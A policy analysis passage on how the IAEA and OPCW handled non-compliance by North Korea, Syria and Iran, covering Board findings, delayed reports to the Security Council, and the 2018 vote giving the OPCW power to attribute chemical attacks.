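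### Resolution 825 and the Agreed Framework

Blix's report reached the Security Council on 6 April. Two days later the Council's president issued a statement of concern. On 11 May, after a month of argument, the UN Security Council (1993) adopted Resolution 825, which "called upon" North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and cooperate with the IAEA. China had opposed anything stronger, so the resolution made no demands and imposed no penalty.

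North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, as WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported at the time. The two waste sites stayed closed to inspectors. That autumn the IAEA's General Conference called on North Korea to cooperate, by 72 votes to 2 with 11 abstentions, and the UN General Assembly did the same by 140 votes to 1 with 9 abstentions. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded large amounts of fuel from the reactor, which Findlay reads as an attempt to frustrate the inspectors. The Board cut off most of the agency's technical assistance to the country on 10 June. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA, though its safeguards agreement remained in force.

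The United States then negotiated with North Korea directly. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze five nuclear facilities in exchange for a promise of fuel oil, two modern power reactors and normal relations with the United States. The IAEA monitored the freeze. North Korea did not have to satisfy the agency about its past nuclear activities until it was due to receive key parts for the new reactors, so the dispute over the waste sites was postponed.

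ElBaradei complained that the deal left North Korea in an "automatic state of noncompliance". His complaint was fair, because the United States had agreed to let North Korea postpone an inspection that the Board had called urgent. But the freeze kept the reactor and the reprocessing plant shut for years, which neither the Board nor the Council had achieved.

The arrangement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea asked the inspectors to leave in December and withdrew from the treaty in January 2003. The Board reported North Korea to the Council again that February, but the Council could not agree on what to do. It first imposed sanctions in October 2006, more than thirteen years after the Board's first report, when North Korea had already tested a nuclear weapon. The IAEA never settled the original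 questions about the plutonium.

### The building at Dair Alzour

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in Dair Alzour, a province in eastern Syria, at a site some accounts call al-Kibar. IAEA inspectors went there once, in June 2008. By then Syria had removed the debris and built over the site, but the inspectors' samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the building had been for missiles and refused further visits, saying the site was military. North Korea had refused inspectors for the same stated reason.

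Some officials in Vienna wanted to call a special inspection. Olli Heinonen, then head of safeguards, argued that the agency had reached an impasse and that such challenges only became more complicated with time. ElBaradei, by now Director General, sent an appeal through a businessman who knew President Bashar al-Assad. The reply thanked him for his efforts and did not deny that the building had been a reactor.

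Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009, also held back. Iran was the larger concern, and according to an American diplomatic cable that Findlay cites, a British adviser told Amano that he could not slay "too many dragons at once".

Heinonen himself told the Americans that if governments would not insist on a routine inspection, he doubted they would back a special one. Syria had also refused a routine inspection at a small, declared research reactor in Damascus, partly because, it said, its staff were busy preparing for an IAEA meeting. At a briefing for Board members in February 2010, the agency's legal adviser said a flat refusal would not be consistent with Syria's obligations, then quickly added that talks about a new date were under way. Heinonen privately called the refusal a "golden ticket" and was frustrated that nobody used it.

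In May 2011 Amano reported that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. Its size and layout resembled a North Korean design, it had access to cooling water from the Euphrates, and it was unsuitable for making missiles. Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian inspector at the agency, said that a reactor there was impossible. His colleagues heard his objections but overruled him, and he says he resigned in protest.

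On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. The 17 votes were enough, although they came from fewer than half of the Board's members. China and Russia voted against. The Board based the finding on Syria's failure to declare the reactor and supply its design, and did not use paragraph 19 this time. Russia argued that a building that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Security Council took no action.

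### What Syria's new government revealed

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the IAEA took samples at three related locations in 2024 and that those from one location contained uranium. Assad fell that December, and in June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised inspectors unrestricted access.

Syria itself reported the largest discovery. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) reports that the government wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 to say it had found nuclear material left over from the Assad years. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current Director General, went to see the material in August. *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (Axios, 2026) notes that the visit followed American diplomacy with Syria and Israel.

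The material came to about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes was in 8,808 finished fuel rods, and the rest was scrap and waste, according to *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. Workers also dug up the reactor's remains. Grossi said the reactor had been nearly complete and was of a type that could quickly make material for weapons (Murphy, 2026).

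On 9 September 2026, the same day it voted on Iran, the Board voted unanimously to end the Syrian case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities* (2026). The resolution terminated the 2011 finding and returned Syria to routine inspections, though the excavation continues.

The IAEA was right about the Syrian reactor in 2011, after only one visit and without Syria's cooperation. But for the next fifteen years it had no access to the fuel, and the uranium was held by a government that lost control of much of its territory in a civil war. As in Romania, the full story came out because new rulers had strong reason to expose the old ones.

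### Whether to ask

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former IAEA deputy director general, James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst, and others have argued that the IAEA's power to request special inspections weakens if it goes unused. Each time the agency doesn't request one in a case like Syria's, the next request looks more exceptional and more like an accusation. Governments can then say, with some justification, that special inspections are only for emergencies. Eventually no official is willing to request one, even though the agency still has the right to do so.

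The usual reply is that making a demand that is refused is worse than making none, because it shows every other government that the agency cannot enforce its rights. The obvious example is North Korea. Blix made the request and the Board backed him without a dissenting vote, but the main result was that North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty.

This reply is less convincing for Syria. It had been turning inspectors away since 2008, so anyone who read the agency's reports could already see the agency's weakness. If Syria had refused a formal request for a special inspection, the Board's decision would also have been easier. In 2011, governors had to judge from photographs and particles what a demolished building had been, while Syria and one of the agency's own inspectors disputed the answer. After a refusal, they would only have had to decide whether Syria had let the inspectors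 in. Bruno Pellaud, another former head of safeguards, said at the time that a refusal would have given the report to the Council "much more substance".

The votes fit his view, with 28 Board members supporting the resolution against North Korea and 17 the one against Syria, but they don't prove it. The case against North Korea also included mismatched samples from a declared plant, and by 2011 the Board was more divided in general. A special inspection might not have found the fuel either, since the IAEA appears to have learned its location only from Syria's letter in 2026. Requesting an inspection would probably have won some votes on the Board, but it seems unlikely to have changed much in the Security Council, where Russia objected that the reactor no longer existed.

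### Goldschmidt's generic resolution

A finding of non-compliance gives inspectors no new rights. After the votes on North Korea in 1993 and Syria in 2011, inspectors had the same legal access as before, and both countries had just shown they would not honour it. Only the Security Council could extend that access, and it would have to deal with the state concerned and its allies.

In *IAEA Safeguards*, Goldschmidt (2008) proposed that the UN Security Council adopt a generic resolution, one that named no country, in advance. If the IAEA later found any state in non-compliance and that state did not cooperate fully, the state would have to accept a temporary protocol giving inspectors wider powers. Goldschmidt drafted model texts for both the resolution and the protocol.

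A generic resolution is attractive because governments would vote on the rule before they knew which states it would affect. It would also change who benefits from deadlock, much as Resolution 1284 tried to do for Iraq. A permanent member can currently protect an ally by vetoing new inspection powers. Under a generic resolution, those powers would already apply, and removing them would require a new resolution that any other permanent member could veto.

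Any permanent member of the Security Council might veto the generic resolution itself, because it can guess which of its allies might later be found in noncompliance. The proposal would also give the Board's vote more serious consequences, so the Board might make fewer findings. Some of the 17 governments that voted to find Syria in noncompliance might have abstained if the finding had automatically led to intrusive inspections.

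A second legal duty would not have got inspectors into the sites at Yongbyon either, because North Korea was already refusing access it was obliged to give. North Korea would have been defying the Council as well as the IAEA, but the Council would still have had to decide how to respond. In Syria, the wider powers would have applied from June 2011, but civil war soon made the site too dangerous to visit, and by 2015 the Islamic State controlled the area.

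## Iran's nuclear file and the Security Council

The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and again in June 2025. Each time it put off reporting this to the Security Council, first for about five months and then for about fifteen. By contrast, when the Board found North Korea in non-compliance in April 1993, its report reached the Council within a week. The IAEA Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline, and governments disagree about how much freedom this leaves them.

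### The first finding

In 2002 Iran faced allegations that it was secretly building nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. The IAEA investigated, and by the following year governments were arguing over whether its secretariat should call Iran's conduct "non-compliance". The George W. Bush administration wanted the secretariat to use the term, expecting that this would automatically send the case to the Security Council. France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and did not want a finding yet.

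Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, asked the agency's lawyers for advice. They concluded that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance, and whether to use the term. They also saw no difference between "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply". His report of November 2003 therefore described Iran's "breaches of its obligation to comply", and the Board copied the wording. According to Findlay's article for the Arms Control Association, as of early 2016 the secretariat had not used "non-compliance" for Iran or in any later case. Since the lawyers considered the terms equivalent, avoiding "non-compliance" mattered only because governments had attached a consequence to that word.

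The Board also had a diplomatic reason to hold back. At talks with ministers in Tehran on 21 October 2003, Iran had offered to suspend uranium enrichment and reprocessing and to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. Peter Jenkins, the former British governor, recalls in an article for the Arms Control Association that the Board chose to support this bargain and that almost every member was content with that choice. Inspectors gained the protocol's wider access in December.

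The bargain broke down, and in September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance under Article XII.C, despite ElBaradei's open opposition. It added, in the language of Article III.B.4, that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence. It left the timing of its report to the Council to a later meeting, hoping that the threat of a report would put pressure on Iran. By Jenkins's count, the Board had reported within days of its finding in every other case up to 2010.

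The pressure did not work, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol the same month, according to an IAEA chronology (2025), so the inspectors lost access before the Council did anything.

The Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the IAEA. When Iran refused, the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. The resolutions also required the agency to check and report whether Iran had suspended enrichment. Findlay considers this reporting pointless, because Iran had made clear from the start that it would never accept the ban.

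### Weapons research and the 2015 deal

Besides enriching uranium, engineers making a nuclear weapon must build a device that compresses the uranium with conventional explosives, and they can test much of this device with another metal in place of the uranium. A comprehensive safeguards agreement concerns nuclear material, so if a test uses none, inspectors have nothing to measure and no clear right to enter the site. The Additional Protocol helps only a little, because the extra declarations it requires concern the nuclear fuel cycle, not warhead design.

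The IAEA investigated Iran's alleged weapons work under the heading "possible military dimensions". One allegation concerned a chamber for high-explosive experiments at Parchin, a military base. Such work could indicate hidden nuclear material, which falls within the agency's mandate. But without uranium to trace, inspectors depended heavily on Iran's willingness to answer questions.

In July 2015 Iran reached a nuclear deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The same day, the IAEA's Director General, Yukiya Amano, signed a separate "road map" with Iran to resolve questions about its past nuclear work. In his final assessment that December, Amano reported no indications of weapons-related activity after 2009. He also rejected some of Iran's civilian explanations as implausible and acknowledged that the agency had been unable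 to do the checks it needed at Parchin.

Some questions were still open, but Amano proposed no further work on them. Both sides had completed the steps in the road map on schedule. The Board closed its consideration of the alleged weapons work, as Iran had long demanded. A political bargain had let the agency examine a subject largely outside its mandate, but the inquiry ended once the agreed steps were complete.

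The main deal gave inspectors much more access, and Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol from 16 January 2016. In return for sanctions relief, Iran also agreed to store most of its centrifuges, convert the Arak reactor so that it could not make significant amounts of plutonium, and send most of its enriched uranium abroad. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, so the wider access lasted about five years.

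The investigation behind the second finding began in 2019, when the agency started asking about uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect that the particles are traces of a nuclear weapons programme that ran until 2003. But the inspectors did not have to prove anything about weapons, because the safeguards agreement covers undeclared uranium.

### The second finding

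In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a resolution adopted on 12 June, the IAEA Board stated that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It said Iran had kept unidentified nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, then moved them to an unknown location. Some uranium from metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000 was also unaccounted for. Iran maintained that it had declared everything.

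By then the Board had passed five resolutions in five years asking Iran to explain. It now found Iran in non-compliance under Article XII.C. It also found, in paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion, and that the case raised questions for the Security Council under Article III.B.4. Each finding gave the Board grounds to report Iran to the Council, but it did not yet do so. In paragraph 6 it undertook to "address the timing and content" of its report later. That paragraph also calls the report "required", so the Board accepted that it had a duty to report but postponed it.

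The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges for its Fordow plant, DW reported. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined.

The Board passed up four more chances to report, which its Western sponsors list in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

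| Board meeting | What the Board did | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Found non-compliance and left the report for later | 19–3–11 |
| September 2025 | Postponed the report | – |
| November 2025 | Asked for information on Iran's uranium stocks; did not report the non-compliance | 19–3–12 |
| March 2026 | Postponed the report | – |
| June 2026 | Recalled the finding and declared itself ready to address the report | 21–3–10 |
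| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23–3–8 |

The sponsors say they delayed to give Iran time to cooperate, and there were reasons for caution. In autumn 2025 Iran and the IAEA had an agreement on how inspectors might return to the bombed sites. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled the agreement after the November resolution. Iran did so even though the resolution did not report it for non-compliance.

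The delay may have won the sponsors some votes, since support rose from 19 to 23. The comparison is rough because the Board's membership changes every year. One of the three votes against came from Burkina Faso in June 2025 and from Niger in November, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*.

### What inspectors could no longer check

Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. The 2015 deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%, and weapons grade is about 90%. If enriched further, the stock would be enough for ten weapons by the agency's measure. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, Murphy reported, but it does not know how much has survived in total.

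The agency withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025 for their safety, its current Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council, according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Iran then suspended cooperation. It later let inspectors into some undamaged sites occasionally, but not into the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Since then, inspectors have carried out checks only at the Bushehr power reactor. Iran has declared a fourth enrichment plant, in Isfahan, but has not told the agency exactly where it is, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

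Once inspectors lose track of nuclear material, they have to find it and measure it again. By November 2026, this gap in tracking had lasted about 18 months in Iran. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its *declared* material.

When the agency made its June 2025 finding, it mainly doubted whether Iran's declarations were complete, because of old material at places Iran had not declared. By 2026 it also could not check whether the declarations were correct.

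### The Council after the report

The Security Council was already divided over Iran when the Board's report arrived. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal, included a "snapback" procedure. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-performance, the old sanctions resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto therefore could not protect the accused state, as was also the case under the rule for Iraq in Resolution 1284.

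The rule was never used in Iraq, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom made a complaint against Iran in 2025. The Council then failed to adopt a draft resolution that would have continued sanctions relief, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The three countries hold that six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 have applied again since 28 September 2025. Russia saw no legal grounds for the snapback. China argued in a July 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*, that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council had finished considering Iran's nuclear programme. Iran takes the same view.

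Snapback could restore the resolutions without a new vote, but it could not force anyone to administer the sanctions. According to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026), the Council disagreed over the committee that should oversee them, and the committee was still paralysed when the IAEA's report arrived. Two permanent members vetoed a new mandate for the panel of experts that monitors violations. France's ambassador dated the veto to 17 September in Sada El-Balad's *فرنسا تطالب إيران باستئناف التعاون الكامل والفعال مع الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. In Newsroom America's *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026), the British ambassador insisted that the sanctions still bind every state but admitted that the Council's work would be harder without the panel.

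On 27 October the Council met to hear Grossi. Russia and China voted against holding the meeting, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and the other eleven members voted in favour. Permanent members cannot veto procedural votes, so the meeting went ahead. Members had voted the same way on 9 June, according to the United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)*. The Board's report had given the Council a reason to discuss Iran that did not depend on the disputed Resolution 2231, but it apparently changed no votes.

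It did not give the Council much new information either, because the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution of 20 November, had already instructed the Director General to send his quarterly reports on Iran to the Council as well as the Board. France wanted the Council to demand immediate compliance, but Russia and China could veto any such demand.

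In 2006 the Council had issued binding orders within the year. The Board followed much the same procedure both times, with a finding, a delay and a report. The outcomes differed mainly because no permanent member used its veto in 2006, and the Board has no control over vetoes.

### Iran's objections and the sponsors' replies

Iran denies that it was ever in non-compliance. IntelliNews reported that Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that what the Board called violations resulted from American and Israeli attacks, which the September 2026 resolution did not mention. PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, objected in November that the Board was blaming the victim.

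This does not rebut the original finding. The Board adopted that finding the day before the first bombs fell, and it concerned particles the agency had been asking about since 2019. But Iran has a better case against the later complaints about access.

Najafi told the Board that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. The sponsors replied that the agency saw no current technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away and could resume work at short notice. Their answer seems to cover radiation and damaged buildings better than the risk of another air raid. In the week of the vote, the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

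But the war does not explain everything Iran has withheld. Grossi told the Council that, except for Bushehr, Iran had not provided information or access even for plants that had not been attacked. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November Iran, Russia and China tied a full return of inspectors to an end to hostilities and guarantees against further attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. These conditions suggest that Iran is partly using access as a bargaining chip. A government that expects more air strikes also has a reason to keep the location of its uranium secret, whether or not it plans to build a bomb.

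*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling". They pointed out that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally. If it could, any state at war or under threat of war could send inspectors home just when other governments most wanted to know what it was doing. The sponsors have a strong legal argument, but one of them, the United States, had helped to bomb the sites they were asking Iran to open.

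Baghaei also said that the resolution did not express an international consensus, because about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support. That is correct, but the Statute requires only a majority. Iran, Russia and China claimed that reporting Iran "lacks a legal basis", while the sponsors argued that the Statute required the Board to report it.

### Whether the Board must report

The Board postponed its report for fifteen months. The sponsors listed the postponements in the same statement in which they called reporting a "mandatory obligation". Their position is consistent only if the Board must report but may choose when.

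Jenkins defends a larger role for political judgement. In his reading, Article XII.C lets the Board decide whether a violation amounts to non-compliance before any duty to report arises, and the Statute does not specify timing. He thinks the Board has in practice asked whether a violation has implications for international peace and security. In the five cases that it had reported for that reason by 2010, he finds evidence of:

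- undeclared work connected to making fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb;
- nuclear material that the state had diverted or never placed under safeguards;
- deliberate breaches and a policy of concealment;
- grounds to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make nuclear weapons.

The Board did not require proof of intent, and in some cases suspicion was enough. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, has also noted that governors did not ask for the level of proof needed for a conviction.

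Like the 2009 international commission, Carlson and Goldschmidt prefer technical criteria. The commission complained that the Board had applied a stricter standard than paragraph 19 does. It also said fear of the consequences had delayed the first finding on Iran by about three years. Jenkins puts the delay at less than two years, counting from November 2003.

He replies that the "unable to verify" test in paragraph 19 is less technical than it looks. It could mean that a state has blocked the inspectors, or that the inspectors lack the evidence to rule out diversion. The first meaning would leave out serious cases, since only three of his five involved a refusal to cooperate. Under the second, someone still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

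Another option would be to let the Director General make the finding, since he is more neutral than the Board. Jenkins thinks ElBaradei, the Director General in 2005, would have blocked that year's finding against Iran. This is a fair warning against assuming that officials in a technical body have no political views, though it is based on only one Director General.

Findlay argues that none of the IAEA's cases followed the path laid out in the Statute, and he calls the drafters "charmingly naive" for assuming that violations would be dealt with quickly. The Board usually wants more inspections before it decides, and it may keep a case in Vienna because it does not trust the Council to handle it. Findlay wants officials and governors to have enough flexibility to separate innocent mistakes from deliberate violations, but he would leave any declaration of non-compliance to the Board and the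 Council, based on the secretariat's evidence and analysis.

### South Korea and Egypt

The Board made no formal finding after inspectors reported serious violations in South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005. South Korean scientists had secretly experimented with undeclared nuclear material over a long period and produced small quantities of fissile material. Some South Korean authorities had initially taken steps that looked like concealment. The Board expressed concern but accepted the government's assurance that it had not known. It also took into account that the work had stopped and the lack of evidence that the government wanted the capacity to make weapons. The Egyptian case involved similar undeclared experiments.

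If any serious violation counts as non-compliance, the Board got both cases wrong. Safeguards agreements exist to prevent undeclared nuclear material, and both countries had used it to make fissile material. Goldschmidt was among those who questioned the South Korean decision.

The test in paragraph 19 might give a different answer. If a state admitted its experiments, opened its laboratories and accounted for every gram of nuclear material, inspectors could perhaps verify that nothing went to weapons. There would then be no finding, however long the state had broken the rules. Advocates of technical criteria would therefore have to choose between punishing past violations and measuring present uncertainty. The two tests could easily have given different results for South Korea.

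Jenkins's test fits the result better because he derived it from what the Board had done. He argues that later events support the Board's judgement that South Korea posed no threat to peace. But the case shared several features with those on his list, including undeclared material, fissile material and possible concealment. The main difference was the government's apparent intentions, which inspectors are badly placed to judge.

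Political judgement of this kind also makes it easy to suspect favouritism. South Korea was an American ally and Egypt a prominent member of the Non-Aligned Movement, so neither of the Board's main camps had much reason to press for a finding against both countries. The evidence does not show that this decided the outcome, but a government in Iran's position could reasonably wonder whether it did.

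Findlay's account fits both cases, but it would fit almost any outcome. He describes how the Board behaves and does not offer a rule for which violations should go to the Council.

Jenkins concedes that a finding against South Korea, followed by a report to the Council, would have been "systemically helpful". It would have set a threshold low enough to include doubtful cases. The Board already had a way to do this without starting a crisis. It had reported Romania and Libya to the Council for information only, and the Council took no action. If the Board reported more violations this way, a report would look less like an accusation, and governors would have less reason to argue over the word "non-compliance". But the Council would also receive more reports it could safely ignore, which might make a serious one easier to ignore.

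The Board's discretion over whether to make a finding is easier to justify than its discretion over when to report one. In the South Korean case, the Board at least had facts to weigh. Once it has found non-compliance and called a report "required", the hard judgement is already made, and delay is mainly a bargaining tool. Iran did not change course during either delay, although the second is a poor test because war began the day after the finding. An earlier report would probably have met the same opposition from Russia and China in the Council. But the fifteen-month postponement made it harder for the sponsors to present the report as a legal duty rather than a political choice.

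## Chemical attacks in Syria and the question of who was responsible

In the nuclear cases, governments argued over powers that the IAEA already had, but after chemical attacks in Syria, the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted to give it a new power. The OPCW checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans states from making, keeping or using such weapons. From 2014 its inspectors could report that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria's civil war, but they had no authority to say who had used them. In June 2018 the member states told them to identify the perpetrators.

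Besides its secretariat, the OPCW has two political bodies. All 193 member states can vote in the Conference of the States Parties, which elects 41 of them to an Executive Council. No member has a veto in either body.

### A mission that could not name anyone

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin in Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, and other countries destroyed everything that left Syria in 2014. Reports of chlorine attacks began while ships were still taking the stockpile away. Chlorine is an industrial chemical that states do not have to declare, but the convention bans its use as a weapon.

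On 29 April 2014 the director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, announced a Fact-Finding Mission, relying on his general authority and Syria's consent. According to the mission's first report (OPCW, 2014), Syria also agreed to the terms of reference. Most of the alleged attacks had taken place in provinces that the government said it did not effectively control.

The Fact-Finding Mission's job was to determine whether anyone had used toxic chemicals as weapons in Syria. It had no mandate to attribute responsibility. The convention does allow some inquiries to do so, as the International Peace Institute (2017) explains. If one member accuses another under Article IX, inspectors investigate whether the accused state used a chemical weapon. If a member asks for help under Article X after an attack, inspectors need not identify who was responsible. Nobody had started an Article IX investigation in Syria.

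The mission concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that someone had used chlorine in three villages between April and August 2014. In February 2015 the OPCW Executive Council expressed serious concern about the finding and condemned the use of chemical weapons "by anyone". The inspectors had not said who was responsible, so the Council could hardly demand that a particular army stop.

### The joint investigation

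On 7 August 2015, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2235, which created a Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify "individuals, entities, groups, or governments" involved in chemical attacks (quoted in Al-Bab's *Syria and chemical weapons*). These included organisers and sponsors as well as those who carried out the attacks. The investigators could take up an incident only if the Fact-Finding Mission had found that it involved, or probably involved, chemical weapons, according to a UN document archived by Syrian Memory.

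The joint investigation held the Syrian armed forces responsible for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It attributed two more attacks, at Marea and Um-Housh, to the Islamic State.

The Security Council had set up the joint investigation for a limited time, so its mandate needed regular renewal. Russia supported the investigation at first but vetoed an extension on 24 October 2017, two days before the investigators' report on Khan Shaykhun. It vetoed two more draft extensions in November, and the investigation ended.

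Russia could end the mandate alone only because it had a time limit. Once it ended, the Fact-Finding Mission could still confirm attacks, but nobody had authority to say who was responsible.

### The vote of June 2018

On 29 May 2018 the United Kingdom and 11 other countries asked for a special session of the Conference, and more than 64 members approved the request (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). The United Kingdom also had its own reason for asking, because in March someone had used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, and the British government blamed Russia.

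The Conference adopted the British draft on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions. The United States and the European Union supported it, while Russia, Iran, Syria and their allies opposed it, according to Reuters' *Russia Envoy* (2018). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, records that 30 other countries backed the draft. Members had to vote even on the agenda, which 98 of them supported. The Conference defeated five proposed amendments, and Burundi withdrew a rival draft after the British one passed.

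The proposal for the new power needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and it won 77%. If abstentions had counted, its 82 votes would have been only 62% of the total and it would have failed.

In paragraph 10 of OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), the Conference told the secretariat to identify the perpetrators in two groups of cases in Syria:

- those in which the Fact-Finding Mission had found use or likely use of chemical weapons, or later did so;
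- those on which the joint investigation had not issued a report.

The secretariat had to report regularly to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General. It also had to preserve evidence and give it to a UN body that helps prosecutors build cases over crimes in Syria.

Outside Syria, the new power was much weaker. A member state investigating a possible attack on its own territory may ask the director-general for experts to help identify those responsible. The secretariat cannot begin such an inquiry itself, and a government that gassed its own citizens would presumably not request one.

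### Whether members could do this by vote

AOL's *Chemical weapons watchdog given extra powers after UK pressure* (2018) reported Russia's claim that attribution "goes beyond the mandate of the OPCW". Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) also objects to the decision's condemnation of the attacks that the joint investigation had attributed to Syria. In Russia's view, the OPCW had no right to evaluate the investigation's results because it had neither set up nor controlled the investigation. In *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), the head of the Russian delegation accused the decision's sponsors of politicising and dividing the organisation.

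The objection about the mandate is serious. The convention does not expressly give the secretariat a standing power to name perpetrators. States can amend the convention, but a single negative vote at an amendment conference blocks a change. If two-thirds of members could add any power by calling it a decision, that protection would mean little, and a government that joined in 1997 could face inspections it had never accepted.

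The sponsors wrote their reply into the decision's preamble. Under Article VIII, the Conference may take decisions on "any questions, matters or issues" within the convention's scope, and it must review compliance and act to promote the convention's purpose. The secretariat must tell the Executive Council about any doubts over compliance that it has been unable to resolve. The convention bans the use of chemical weapons, so asking who used them seems to fall within a review of compliance.

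The preamble also points to a rule in the convention's verification annex that requires inspectors investigating an alleged attack to report anything, such as impurities in a sample, that might help identify the *origin* of the weapons. Paragraph 10 uses this language when it orders the secretariat to identify perpetrators "by identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. The drafters were clearly trying to present the new task as an extension of an existing one.

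This stretches the word "origin", since information about a weapon's origin might reveal which factory made the sarin, but not which commander ordered the attack. The annex also concerns investigations that the convention provides for, while Üzümcü had set up the Fact-Finding Mission separately. But Russia's claim is also too strong, because an Article IX investigation can already examine whether a named state used chemical weapons. The members had given the secretariat a new way to begin such an inquiry and a wider range of evidence to consider. On balance, the sponsors had the better legal argument, mostly because Article VIII gives the Conference broad powers.

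Kalamanov's warning about division was partly right. Members could not agree on a final document at the review conference that ended in late 2018 because of disputes over Syria and attribution, and the governments that had warned of division were the ones refusing to agree. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that Syria opposed any mention of the joint investigation's findings.

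### How the attribution team works

The secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team to carry out the decision. The team investigates incidents that the Fact-Finding Mission has found to be confirmed or likely chemical attacks. It collects evidence on where the weapon came from, compares that evidence with several hypotheses about what happened, and decides whether there are "reasonable grounds" to believe that a particular party was responsible.

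International commissions of inquiry commonly use this standard of proof. It is lower than the standard for a criminal conviction, which suits a team that cannot compel anyone to testify. Assad's government refused to cooperate, and no member of the team entered Syria until February 2025.

Even so, the team's most recent report, published in January 2026, reached a specific conclusion. According to OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), there are reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on 1 October 2016, hitting a cave system near Kafr Zeita between 19:00 and 19:40. The team spent 21 months on this single incident and finished more than nine years after it happened.

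By then the team had issued five reports on seven attacks. Together with the joint investigation's findings, they cover 13:

| Attack | Investigated by | Held responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Three attacks, 2014 and 2015 | Joint investigation | Syrian armed forces |
| Marea, 21 August 2015 | Joint investigation | Islamic State |
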